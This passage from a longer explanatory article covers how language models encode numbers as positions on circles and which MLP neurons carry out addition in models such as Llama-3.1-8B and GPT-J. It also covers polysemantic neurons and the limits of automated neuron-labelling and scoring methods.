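
Only the binary code is distributed. The code with copies uses the most neurons, and ablating any one of them does no harm, but any one neuron is still enough to identify a number. So a long list of neurons or a small effect from a single ablation is not evidence of a distributed code.

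In the binary code, one neuron responds to every odd number and no even ones, and the network uses it every time. The first and third premises of the neuron argument are therefore true of this neuron. The fifth is false if the ability in question is naming the number, because knowing that a number is odd still leaves four possibilities.

### Numbers as angles on circles

Language models appear to store numbers partly as positions on circles. On a circle with a period of 10, each step of one is a turn of 36 degrees, and ten steps lead back to the start, so 2, 12 and 22 share a position. In coordinates, the number $n$ on a circle of period $T$ is at

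$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

Researchers call these coordinates Fourier features. The position on the circle gives the remainder when $n$ is divided by $T$, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. On the circle of period 10, 18 is at 288 degrees and 4 is at 144 degrees. The angles add up to 432 degrees, which is a full turn plus 72 degrees, the position of 18 + 4 = 22.

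The same addition on six circles looks like this:

| Period | Remainders of 18 and 4 | Remainder of the sum | Numbers from 0 to 99 that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 | All 50 even numbers |
| 5 | 3 and 4 | 2 | 2, 12, 22, ..., 92 |
| 10 | 8 and 4 | 2 | The same ten numbers |
| 20 | 18 and 4 | 2 | 2, 22, 42, 62, 82 |
| 50 | 18 and 4 | 22 | 22 |
| 100 | 18 and 4 | 22 | 22 |

No single remainder up to period 50 determines the answer, but the combination does. The combination still cannot distinguish 22 from 122, because all six periods divide 100 and the two numbers have the same position on every circle. A model that also has to answer 122 needs another signal for the hundreds.

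The circle of period 100 could in principle distinguish all the numbers from 0 to 99 without help. But 22 and 23 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a small error would turn one into the other, while on the circle of period 2 they are on opposite sides. Suppose each circle raises a candidate's logit by the cosine of the angle between the candidate and the correct answer, 22:

| Candidate | All six circles | Without period 2 | Period 100 alone |
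|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 1.000 |
| 42 | 3.50 | 2.50 | 0.309 |
| 24 | 3.27 | 2.27 | 0.992 |
| 32 | 3.12 | 2.12 | 0.809 |
| 23 | 3.06 | 4.06 | 0.998 |

With all six circles, 22 leads every other number below 100 by at least 2.5. Without the circle of period 2, its lead over 23 falls from 2.94 to 0.94, and the odds of 22 against 23 drop from about 19:1 to about 2.6:1. The model would still answer 22, so measuring only accuracy would miss this circle's contribution.

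In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found evidence of such circles in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They approximated the vector at a number's token with nine quantities: the number itself, and a sine and a cosine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call the whole shape a generalized helix because a line combined with a circle makes a helix.

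Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses this helix by replacing the first number's vector in a sum with a different number's vector. At the best layer, inserting the real vector raised the logit of the new correct answer by 8.34, while inserting only the helix approximation raised it by 7.21. An approximation from the nine directions in which the vectors vary most raised it by 6.13, and one built from powers of the number raised it by 3.09. The helix thus captures most of what GPT-J uses for addition. On three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix approximation did worse than the nine directions, so number vectors have some structure that the helix misses.

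Kantamneni and Tegmark also asked why a model would use circles when it could add along a line. A line fitted GPT-J's number vectors closely ($R^2 = 0.997$), but adding positions along it gave the right answer for fewer than 20 percent of sums up to 100, while GPT-J solves over 80 percent. The line's errors were small, but still larger than the gap between neighbouring numbers.

### Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18

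The helix describes vectors rather than neurons, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, identified neurons in one MLP block of Llama-3.1-8B that compute positions on the helix's circles. They studied sums of two numbers from 1 to 100 and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "what month is six months after August?"

They began by searching the residual stream for a few directions that hold the answer. An optimization procedure adjusts a set of directions, the columns of a matrix $R$, until swapping the activity along them between two prompts has the intended effect:

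$$h_{\text{new}} = h_o + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o)$$

Here $h_o$ is the vector from the original prompt and $h_c$ is the vector from another prompt. If the directions encode the sum, swapping in activity from "6+8=" should make the model answer 14 whatever the original numbers were. Immediately after the MLP block of layer 18, a swap along 16 of the 4,096 dimensions produced the expected answer for 96.6 percent of test pairs. In the calendar and clock questions, Feucht and colleagues could swap each of the two inputs separately just before this block, but not cleanly just after it, so the block seems to combine the inputs into a sum. The evidence is weaker for plain addition, where swapping one input before the block worked only 62 to 64 percent of the time.

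They then measured how much of each neuron's output vector $v_n$ lies along the answer's directions:

$$\omega_n = \frac{\lVert R^\top v_n\rVert}{\lVert v_n\rVert}$$

Of the block's 14,336 neurons, 28 (0.2 percent) scored above 0.4, a cutoff Feucht and colleagues chose by eye. A random vector would score about 0.06. The 28 include all but one of the neurons that passed the same test for months, weekdays or hours.

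The table gives the model's accuracy after three interventions on layer 18. It covers offsets of up to one full cycle for the calendar and clock questions.

| Task | Intact model | 28 neurons set to zero | All other neurons in the block set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 3.0% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 20.4% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 14.6% |
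| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 16.3% |

Zeroing 28 neurons reduced the number of correct sums by about three quarters. Zeroing the other 14,308 lowered accuracy by only 8 points, so zeroing a random 28 of those would presumably have had very little effect. This is unusually strong evidence that a small set of neurons carries out most of one layer's part in a calculation.

The attention heads and the other 31 MLP blocks stayed intact throughout. Other layers still have to bring the two numbers to the last token and turn the finished sum into an answer, so the 86 percent figure doesn't mean that 28 neurons perform 86 percent of addition.

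### How the neurons add up to an arrow

When Feucht and colleagues plotted each neuron's average activation against the sum, the activation rose and fell with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Each neuron's output vector was also best aligned with the circle of the same period. The neurons for one period therefore all add to the residual stream within the same plane, and their contributions sum to a vector whose angle gives the remainder when the sum is divided by that period.

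On the circle of period 5, the number 22 has a remainder of 2 and lies at 144 degrees. Suppose one neuron's output vector points along the horizontal axis and another's points along the vertical axis. If their activations are −0.81 and 0.59, their contributions add up to an arrow at 144 degrees. The horizontal neuron alone can't determine the remainder, because its activation would also be −0.81 for a remainder of 3, at 216 degrees. The vertical neuron distinguishes the two, because its activation would be −0.59 for a remainder of 3. In Llama-3.1-8B, six neurons jointly represent numbers on this circle.

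Feucht and colleagues plotted the model's actual arrows for "four hours after 18:00". The arrows for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 pointed in the right directions, but the neurons for periods 50 and 100 were nearly inactive. The numbers 2 and 22 have the same positions on all four active circles, so these neurons can't distinguish 22:00 from 02:00, and something else in the model must rule out 02:00. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their cutoff excluded some neurons with long periods. When they kept only the 28 neurons, most of the additional errors in plain addition came from sums of two large numbers.

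Adding angles is harder for a neural network than it sounds, because the position of a sum depends on products of the inputs' positions:

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\,\cos b - \sin a\,\sin b$$

A gated neuron multiplies two quantities, so it is well suited to this. On questions about hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons had one input vector that responded mainly to the starting time and another that responded mainly to the number of hours to add. In neuron 8887, for example, one factor is large when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other is large when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5. In plain addition, however, both input vectors of every neuron responded to both numbers. The formula is therefore a plausible but unproven account of how the neurons add. Kantamneni and Tegmark also proposed it for GPT-J, whose neurons aren't gated, and couldn't isolate the step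 in the model.

Two of the 28 neurons handle the circle of period 2. Neuron 10297 responds to sums of an even and an odd number, and neuron 1712 responds to sums of two even numbers. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed only these two, probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity, as in the toy calculation without period 2. The model's answers became less precise, but no particular group of them was removed. A label such as "the result is even" would also fit neuron 1712 poorly, since the neuron doesn't respond to sums of two odd numbers, which are even too.

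The 28 neurons represent numbers even when the question is about months or weekdays. For "six months after August", the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues transplanted the answer's directions from questions about months into addition prompts, the model gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60 percent of cases, and it never gave a month. The extra 100 would be expected from circles that represent 14 and 114 identically, though Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model leaves out the hundreds when it works with months. Even for questions the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the transplant revealed the correct sum 63 percent of the time, so the model had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum to the right month.

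Feucht and colleagues also changed positions on the circles directly, using directions they had found on plain addition problems. This could steer answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours toward a chosen target, which supports the claim that the model uses the circles. But the steering used ten times the circles' usual radius and still failed on some prompts, including "three months after January", so the circles in layer 18 don't fully determine what later layers do.

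### One percent of GPT-J's neurons

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced how GPT-J adds two numbers. In their account, attention heads in layers 9 to 14 move the two numbers to the last token, MLP blocks 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and blocks 19 to 27 convert it into logits. They call this the "Clock" algorithm because adding angles resembles turning the hand of a clock.

GPT-J still solved 80 percent of the addition prompts when all but 4,587 of its MLP neurons, or 1 percent, were replaced with their averages. The neurons kept were those with the largest effects, as estimated from gradients. The intact model solves 80.5 percent of all sums, so if the prompts included only sums it normally gets right, as in the patching experiments, the result corresponds to about 64 percent of all sums.

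Waves describe most of these neurons well. Kantamneni and Tegmark approximated the input to each neuron's nonlinearity as a linear term plus waves in the two numbers and their sum, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When these approximations replaced the real values, the language model kept roughly 75 percent of its performance.

Ablating some neurons raised the average logit of the correct answer but lowered accuracy. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that these ablations help a great deal on some prompts and not at all on others. For example, the correct answer might have a logit of 10 on each of two sums, with its closest rival at 9. If an ablation changed these logits to 14 and 10 on one sum and to 9 and 9.5 on the other, the correct answer's average logit would rise from 10 to 11.5, but accuracy would fall from 100 to 50 percent. A researcher who looked only at the average logit would conclude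 that the ablated neurons had been hurting performance. Kantamneni and Tegmark used accuracy to decide how many neurons to keep.

GPT-J's mistakes are also consistent with it representing numbers as positions on circles. Among its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 percent were too small and 27.9 percent too large by exactly 10. An answer that is off by 10 still has the right position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so the error lies in the longer periods. These mistakes are weaker evidence than the interventions, because a model with separate neurons for the last digit and for rough size could make the same ones.

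The helix explained the sum less well in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think that model's gated neurons may support other methods, and they note that the heuristic neurons in Llama-3-8B look different from the neurons they found in GPT-J.

### Separate groups for units, tens and hundreds

Baeumel and colleagues divided the neurons by digit position instead of by period. They gave Llama-3-8B sums of three-digit numbers without carrying, such as "347 + 231 =", and sorted them by the pair of digits in one place, here 7 and 1 for the units. They then compared how much a neuron's activation differs between the pairs with how much it varies within them:

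$$F = \frac{\sum_c N_c\,(\mu_c - \mu)^2}{\sum_c N_c\,\sigma_c^2}$$

Here $c$ is a digit pair, $N_c$ is the number of prompts with that pair, $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the neuron's mean and variance on those prompts, and $\mu$ is its overall mean. The digit pair accounts for a share $F/(1+F)$ of the neuron's variance. In their main addition test, Baeumel and colleagues used cutoffs for $F$ between 0.5 and 0.9, depending on the digit position. The minimum share of variance needed to qualify therefore ranged from a third to just under a half.

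With these cutoffs, the groups for units, tens and hundreds together contained 60.3 percent of the MLP neurons in an average layer, or about 8,600 neurons. To test these groups, Baeumel and colleagues copied one group's activations from one sum into another. For example, copying the units group from "261 + 512 =", whose answer is 773, into "347 + 231 =" should change the answer from 578 to 573. In Llama-3-8B, only the intended digit changed in 51 percent of cases for units, 33 percent for tens and 68.5 percent for hundreds. The rates were lower in Llama-3-70B, at 24, 15 and 33.5 percent.

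Swapping these groups often changed one digit of the answer and left the others alone. This is much more informative than a disturbed answer alone, which would be unsurprising given how large the groups are. Swapping the hundreds group raised the probability of the intended answer from 0.23 to 45.79 percent, while no answer with other changed digits gained more than about 5 percentage points.

Carrying seems to depend on something other than the three groups. When Baeumel and colleagues copied the units group from a sum that carries a 1 into the tens, the model usually produced the new units digit but didn't add the 1 to the tens. So the three groups can supply the digits of a simple sum, but they don't explain all of addition.

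### Why the counts differ

Of the three studies, one found that addition involves 28 neurons, another found that it involves 1 percent of neurons, and the third found that it involves 60.3 percent. These results are compatible because each study counted something different.

| Count | Which neurons | Where | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28, or 0.2% of one block | Output vector lies largely along the answer's directions | Layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B | Ablate them or the rest of the block |
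| 4,587, or 1% | Largest estimated effect on the answer | All of GPT-J | Keep them and average out the other MLP neurons |
| 60.3% per layer | Activation varies with the digits in one place | Layers 15 to 24 of Llama-3-8B | Copy one digit's group from another sum |

The largest count comes from the least strict criterion. Once attention heads have brought two numbers to the last token, thousands of neurons will vary with the numbers' digits, but many of these neurons may have little effect on the answer. Baeumel and colleagues copied each group as a whole, which shows that the group affects the answer but not that every neuron in it does.

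The smallest count, 28 neurons, comes from a single block of Llama-3.1-8B with the rest of the model intact. That is 0.006 percent of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons, but the 28 depend on neurons in other layers that the study didn't count. GPT-J's 4,587 neurons had to carry out more of the computation, because the researchers averaged out the other neurons in every MLP block. Nikankin and colleagues used a similar method on Llama-3-8B and kept 1.5 percent of the neurons per layer in the second half of the model, close to GPT-J's 1 percent.

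These counts also depend on cutoffs. A threshold lower than 0.4 would have added neurons to the 28, and a target of 95 percent of prompts instead of 80 would have required more than 1 percent of GPT-J's neurons. The claim that "addition uses 28 neurons" is therefore incomplete without the layer, the criterion and how much performance remained.

### Heuristic neurons and waves

Some heuristic neurons and Fourier neurons are probably the same neurons described in two ways. Suppose a neuron's activation is a wave of period 10 that peaks when the result ends in 2. The prompts that activate it most are exactly those whose result ends in 2, so it would easily pass the overlap test that Nikankin and colleagues used and be labeled as responding to that last digit.

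The label would be correct, but it would leave out most of the wave. This neuron's activation is at 81 percent of its peak when the result ends in 1 or 3, and strongly negative when the result ends in 7. Digit labels may have similarly missed the lower activation levels of the neurons that Du and colleagues studied.

Baeumel and colleagues found a similar correspondence among the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each digit position in each layer. Neuron 136 in layer 19 responds to even results and belongs to the units group, while neuron 2705 in layer 23 responds to results from 900 to 999 and belongs to the hundreds group. They suggest that heuristic neurons may be fragments of the circuits for single digits. They call the comparison small and preliminary, and it relied on inspecting plots, so it doesn't show how many heuristic neurons fit this account.

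Range neurons are harder to describe as waves. A wave of period 100 that peaks at 165 also peaks at 65 and 265, whereas the subtraction neuron in Llama-3-8B has a single band from 150 to 180. Part of the difference may arise because Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to the input of the nonlinearity, while Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activations after it. A nonlinearity that removes negative values turns a smooth wave into separate bands, but would still leave a band at every peak. A single band would require several waves that reinforce one another only around 165.

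Enough waves can add up to any pattern over a limited range of numbers, so describing a range neuron as a sum of waves is informative only if a few fixed periods suffice. The evidence that they do is fairly good for GPT-J and for the 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, but much weaker for the thousands of labelled neurons in Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are different models, so researchers can't match neurons between the two studies by number. A fair comparison would fit both the range and wave descriptions to the same neurons and test which better predicts their activations on new arithmetic problems and the errors caused by ablating them.

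## Polysemantic neurons and what their labels leave out

A range and a wave both describe how a neuron behaves on arithmetic prompts. In ordinary text, the same neuron may respond to something unrelated, such as a legal phrase or a type of bracket. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts and monosemantic if it responds to only one. One proposed cause of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons.

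Several other kinds of neuron can look polysemantic:

| What the neuron fires on | Polysemantic? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Results from 150 to 180 | No | One rule covers all 31 numbers, so the concept is broad but single |
| "Bank" in texts about lenders and about rivers | Not necessarily | The neuron may respond to the word, whatever its sense |
| Odd numbers, as one of three neurons in a binary code | No | The neuron has one meaning, although it takes all three neurons to identify a number |
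| Two to four unrelated results of divisions | Yes | No simple rule connects the results |

A neuron can be both polysemantic and part of a distributed code, for example if a neuron for odd numbers also fires on semicolons. Having several labels doesn't make a neuron polysemantic, though. Neuron 9208 in Llama-3-8B has three labels for addition, but the numbers it promotes most form a single range. The definition also depends on what counts as "unrelated", and people can reasonably disagree about that.

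### The same word or the same meaning

Words with several senses are a hard case, because a neuron that fires for both kinds of bank may be combining two concepts or responding to one word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tried to separate these explanations. They chose 407 nouns and verbs from a collection of sentences in which people had marked the sense of each word. They then compared the MLP activations at the chosen word for four kinds of sentence pair:

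| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "Bank" as a lender in both | "Bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
| Different word | "Bank" and a synonym | "Bank" and an unrelated word |

They measured how much more the activations overlap when two sentences share only a word than when they share only a meaning:

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{word only}} - M_{\text{meaning only}}}{M_{\text{both}} - M_{\text{neither}}}$$

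Here $M$ is the average overlap for one kind of pair. The ratio is positive if sharing a word matters more than sharing a meaning, and it was positive in all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 to 0.29 with depth, so meaning mattered relatively more in later layers.

Confusion between words and meanings affects how researchers count polysemantic neurons. Among the neurons that a standard score flagged as polysemantic, about 57 percent of the pairs of inputs that activated them shared a word, though this figure covers only inputs containing words with several senses. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the score for neurons that detect particular words, 6.5 percent of the flagged neurons in GPT-2's layer 6 lost the flag, as did an average of 10.4 percent across layers. By this measure, the confusion accounts for a minority of the flagged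 neurons, but they consider the result a lower bound because the correction covered only the top 50 detectors for each word.

They also separated neurons that distinguish a word's two senses from "sense-blind" neurons, whose activity is similar for both. A neuron that responds to nouns in general would also count as sense-blind for "bank", so they searched separately for neurons that respond reliably to one word and much less to others. In GPT-2, 67.3 percent of these word-specific neurons were sense-blind, and only 0.1 percent clearly distinguished the senses.

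For 53 words, they then ablated equal numbers of neurons of each type and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Ablating the neurons for one sense raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Ablating the neurons for the opposite sense changed it by +0.55 and −0.10, and ablating sense-blind neurons changed it by −0.07 and +0.17. Ablating random neurons lowered it by 0.64 and 0.32, so changes of a few tenths may be noise, but the increase of 2.62 is much larger.

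If a neuron fires for "bank" in every sense, the correct label is "the word *bank*", not "finance". If it is labeled "finance", it fails the first premise of the single-neuron argument, that the neuron responds to the named concept, because the label names the wrong concept. A better label would fix this, but it wouldn't help with a neuron that has no single concept.

### How language models write and score labels

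Inspecting hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand is impractical, so researchers use language models to label them. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced the procedure that most later work adapts:

1. Researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect the excerpts that activate the neuron most.
2. A language model called the explainer reads these excerpts and writes a short description of what they have in common.
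3. Another model, the simulator, reads only the description and predicts the neuron's activation on every token of new excerpts, on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations $\hat a_t$ and the real ones $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2\,\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the neuron's activity, and 0 means they have no linear relation to it. The square of the score is the share of the variance in the activations that the predictions capture after the best linear rescaling, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64 percent.

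OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. The labels' average score was only 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024). OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons scoring at least 0.8, well under 1 percent of the total, and described most of them as not very interesting.

Later methods produce much higher scores. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, labeled all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They generated 25 descriptions for each neuron and used a simulator trained for the task to pick the best. On a subset that people had also labeled, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. These scores aren't directly comparable with those for GPT-2 XL, because the models, texts and simulators all differ.

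Low scores don't always mean that a neuron is polysemantic. For one neuron in the last layer, five descriptions scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The best one identified word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB", while the worst mentioned technical information and official documents. The neuron's pattern was fairly simple, but most of the descriptions missed it.

Labels also leave out activity that the explainer isn't given. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes how OpenAI's method set negative activations to zero before passing them to the explainer. That would be a serious omission for Llama's gated neurons, which can be strongly negative, so Choi and colleagues labeled each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. One neuron is most positive on references to the east, including the east coast of the United States, and most negative on references to the Pacific Northwest.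 Choi and colleagues still relied on the strongest activations, and they noticed cases where the model's behavior depended on weaker ones.

### Scores that need a baseline

The texts used to score a neuron's label can inflate the score. OpenAI scored each label on five excerpts that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones, and its files list the strong excerpts first. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) showed that a rule using only this order averaged 0.227 across 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, higher than the 0.160 average for GPT-4's predictions from the labels.

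Choi and colleagues also mixed strongly activating texts with random ones, so a similar baseline would make their score of 0.61 easier to interpret. Chen doesn't conclude that labels are worthless, and also tested 49 features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations in terms of more readable features. On texts chosen to remove such cues, one simulator scored 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

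An individual unit's score may be unreliable even when the average across units is stable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same sparse-autoencoder features repeatedly on newly drawn texts. Stable differences between features accounted for essentially none of the variation in simulation scores, and the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another little or no more than expected by chance. If this also holds for neurons, an average over thousands of labels is informative, but a high score for one neuron may not recur on new texts. Scores also depend on the choice of simulator, and *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) points out that a high score may reflect the simulator's own skill at matching patterns.

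### Predicting activity and explaining behavior

Even a perfect correlation would show only that a label predicts when the neuron is active. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. It might cause later layers to capitalize the next word or help count sentences. The label "periods" would predict its activity equally well in either case.

OpenAI also proposed a more demanding test, called ablation scoring, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain. Researchers replace the neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions and measure how much the language model's output changes. They compare this with the change from replacing the activations with their average:

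$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{simulated}}}{D_{\text{average}}}$$

Here $D$ is the average distance between the model's normal output probabilities and those after the replacement. The score is 1 if the predictions preserve the neuron's effect perfectly and 0 if they do no better than the neuron's average activation. OpenAI found that correlation was a reasonable proxy for this score and used it for most of its results, because ablation scoring requires much more computation.

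Ablation scoring measures the quality of a neuron's label rather than the neuron's importance. Suppose replacing one neuron's activations with their average changes the output by 0.1, and replacing them with the activations predicted from the label changes it by 0.02. The score is 0.8. Another neuron with changes of 0.001 and 0.0002 also scores 0.8, although it has only a hundredth of the effect. None of these scores therefore supports the fifth premise, that the neuron accounts for a large share of performance.

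### Testing labels for errors

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. It checked for false positives, where the text contains the labeled concept but the neuron doesn't fire, and false negatives, where the neuron fires on something the label doesn't cover.

The neurons fired on only 64 percent of the test sentences that contained the labeled concept, and the labels covered only 50 percent of the sentences on which the neurons fired. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday, and it also fired on a sentence about Philadelphia. One would expect false negatives like the Philadelphia sentence, which the label missed, from a polysemantic neuron, but an overly narrow label would produce them too. False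 positives like the Thursday sentence suggest that the label is too broad.

Labels with these errors can still score highly because the original test used so few texts. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", five random excerpts have about a 0.5 percent chance of revealing the mistake.

Researchers have also tested whether the labels help find neurons that affect the model's answers. They grouped neurons with similar labels, such as numbers, verbs or locations, and gave the model tasks that depend on each group's concept. To test the location neurons, for example, they gave the model the prompt "The capital of Canada is", replaced the group's activations with those from a prompt about another place, and checked whether the answer changed to match that place.

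On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as randomly chosen neurons, though labels about numbers did better than chance. In every task, the labels did much worse than a simple method that chose neurons active on the relevant words in the task's prompts and inactive on the other words. In the first layer, the top 20 percent of neurons by this measure, which was still hundreds of neurons, produced 80 percent of the causal effect.

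Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behavior as the neuron's label predicted. This is strong evidence against treating GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons as causal explanations. Some single neurons in other models do matter, such as the state-to-capital neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B, so the finding doesn't generalize to every model.

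### Giving a neuron several labels

One way to explain a neuron with several meanings is to describe each of them. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) does this by collecting 1,000 excerpts from the top 1 percent of a neuron's average activations. PRISM turns each excerpt into a vector that represents its meaning, sorts the vectors into five clusters, and has Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro describe each cluster. Its descriptions of neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, earlier a candidate for a single meaning, were about quantities, personal experiences and words such as "a" and "an".

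To test a description, the researchers generated new texts about the concept and compared the neuron's activity on these and on control texts. The score, called AUC, is the probability that a text about the concept activates the neuron more than a control text does, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Best of PRISM's five | 0.85 | 0.71 |
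| Average of PRISM's five | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| One description from an earlier method | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Best of five taken from other neurons | 0.65 | not reported |

The 0.85 is impressive, but it is high partly because it is the best of five descriptions. In GPT-2 XL, the best of five descriptions borrowed from other neurons scored 0.65, and the average borrowed description scored 0.52, so PRISM's descriptions do capture something about their own neurons. But in GPT-2 XL, PRISM's average description was no better than a single description from the earlier method, and in Llama it was close to chance, so several of the five meanings may be weak or wrong.

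PRISM always produces five descriptions per neuron, so it estimates polysemanticity from how different the descriptions are rather than by counting the neuron's meanings. These estimates didn't rise or fall consistently with layer depth.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of meanings per neuron vary. GPT-4o first writes broad descriptions and splits them into separate conditions, such as "activates on the # symbol in comments". A clustering algorithm groups similar conditions and chooses one to represent each group. GPT-4o then revises each chosen condition up to five times, using scores from a simulator as feedback.

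| Model | Meanings per neuron | Score before revision | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

The ranges cover the averages for four layers in each model. Revision improved the scores by roughly 0.05 to 0.10, which suggests that some of the initial error came from imprecise wording. The numerical comparison was with the same method without revision, so it doesn't show how much splitting the labels helped.

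An average of five meanings per neuron is weaker evidence of polysemanticity than it seems. The average is probably not typical, because Liu and colleagues analyzed the 200 neurons in each layer that were active most often. It also depends on how finely the method divides a concept. For neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, the method found three meanings: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and populated places anywhere. An older method described the same neuron as responding to certain American cities, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often in connection with a university. One broad concept, "American university towns", might cover most of what the neuron responds to. Another neuron got six descriptions, all related to programming.

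### Activation ranges and collateral damage

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, kept the idea of several meanings but assigned each one to a range of activation strengths. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the vector that passes between layers, not MLP neurons. For each coordinate and concept, they calculated the average activation $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on texts about that concept, and took the range

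$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\ \mu + 2.5\sigma]$$

If the activations follow a bell curve, this range contains almost 99 percent of them. To erase a concept, the researchers set a coordinate to zero only when its activation was inside the range, and compared this with always setting it to zero.

The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, after an attempt to erase one category of text, such as sports news. AG-News has four categories and DBPedia-14 has fourteen.

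| Model and dataset | Target category: always zeroed | Target category: range only | Other categories: always zeroed | Other categories: range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AG-News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DBPedia-14 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Zeroing the coordinates only when their activations fell within a range removed the target category almost as completely as always zeroing them, and did less harm to the other categories and to general language ability. On AG-News, always zeroing the coordinates raised Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.0 to 12.8, while zeroing within the range raised it to 8.0. The strength of an activation therefore carries information that an "on or off" label would omit.

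Even with ranges, though, Llama's accuracy on the other categories still fell by 48 to 66 points. Ranges this wide can overlap a great deal, although Haider and colleagues describe the activations for different concepts as having limited overlap. If the activations for two concepts follow bell curves of equal width with averages two standard deviations apart, the range for one concept contains about 69 percent of the other's activations. The ranges overlap unless the averages are at least five standard deviations apart.

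The experiment also doesn't show how much of the damage came from polysemanticity. The researchers changed 30 percent of the coordinates in one layer of Llama and 50 percent in GPT-2, which might disrupt a model even if every coordinate had one meaning. In a related analysis of GPT-2, they counted a coordinate as polysemantic if it ranked among the most active 30 percent for more than one category. More than 60 percent of these coordinates were shared between positive and negative film reviews. A coordinate that responds to film reviews in general would meet this definition, even though it represents only one broad concept.

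In BERT, by contrast, always zeroing half of the coordinates in one layer lowered accuracy on the target AG-News category by only 27 points, and accuracy on the other categories rose by about one point. Zeroing coordinates can reduce accuracy on other categories, but the size of the effect depends on the model and has to be measured.

### What follows for a neuron's share of a task

Polysemanticity most directly weakens the inference from "the neuron fired" to "the concept is present". Suppose the subtraction neuron for results from 150 to 180 also fired on phone numbers and French verbs. In 10,000 excerpts of ordinary text, 10 might contain such a subtraction, and another 90 might contain a phone number or a French verb. If the neuron fired on all 100, only 10 percent of the excerpts it fired on would contain the subtraction. The second premise, that the label describes most of what the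 neuron does, would be false.

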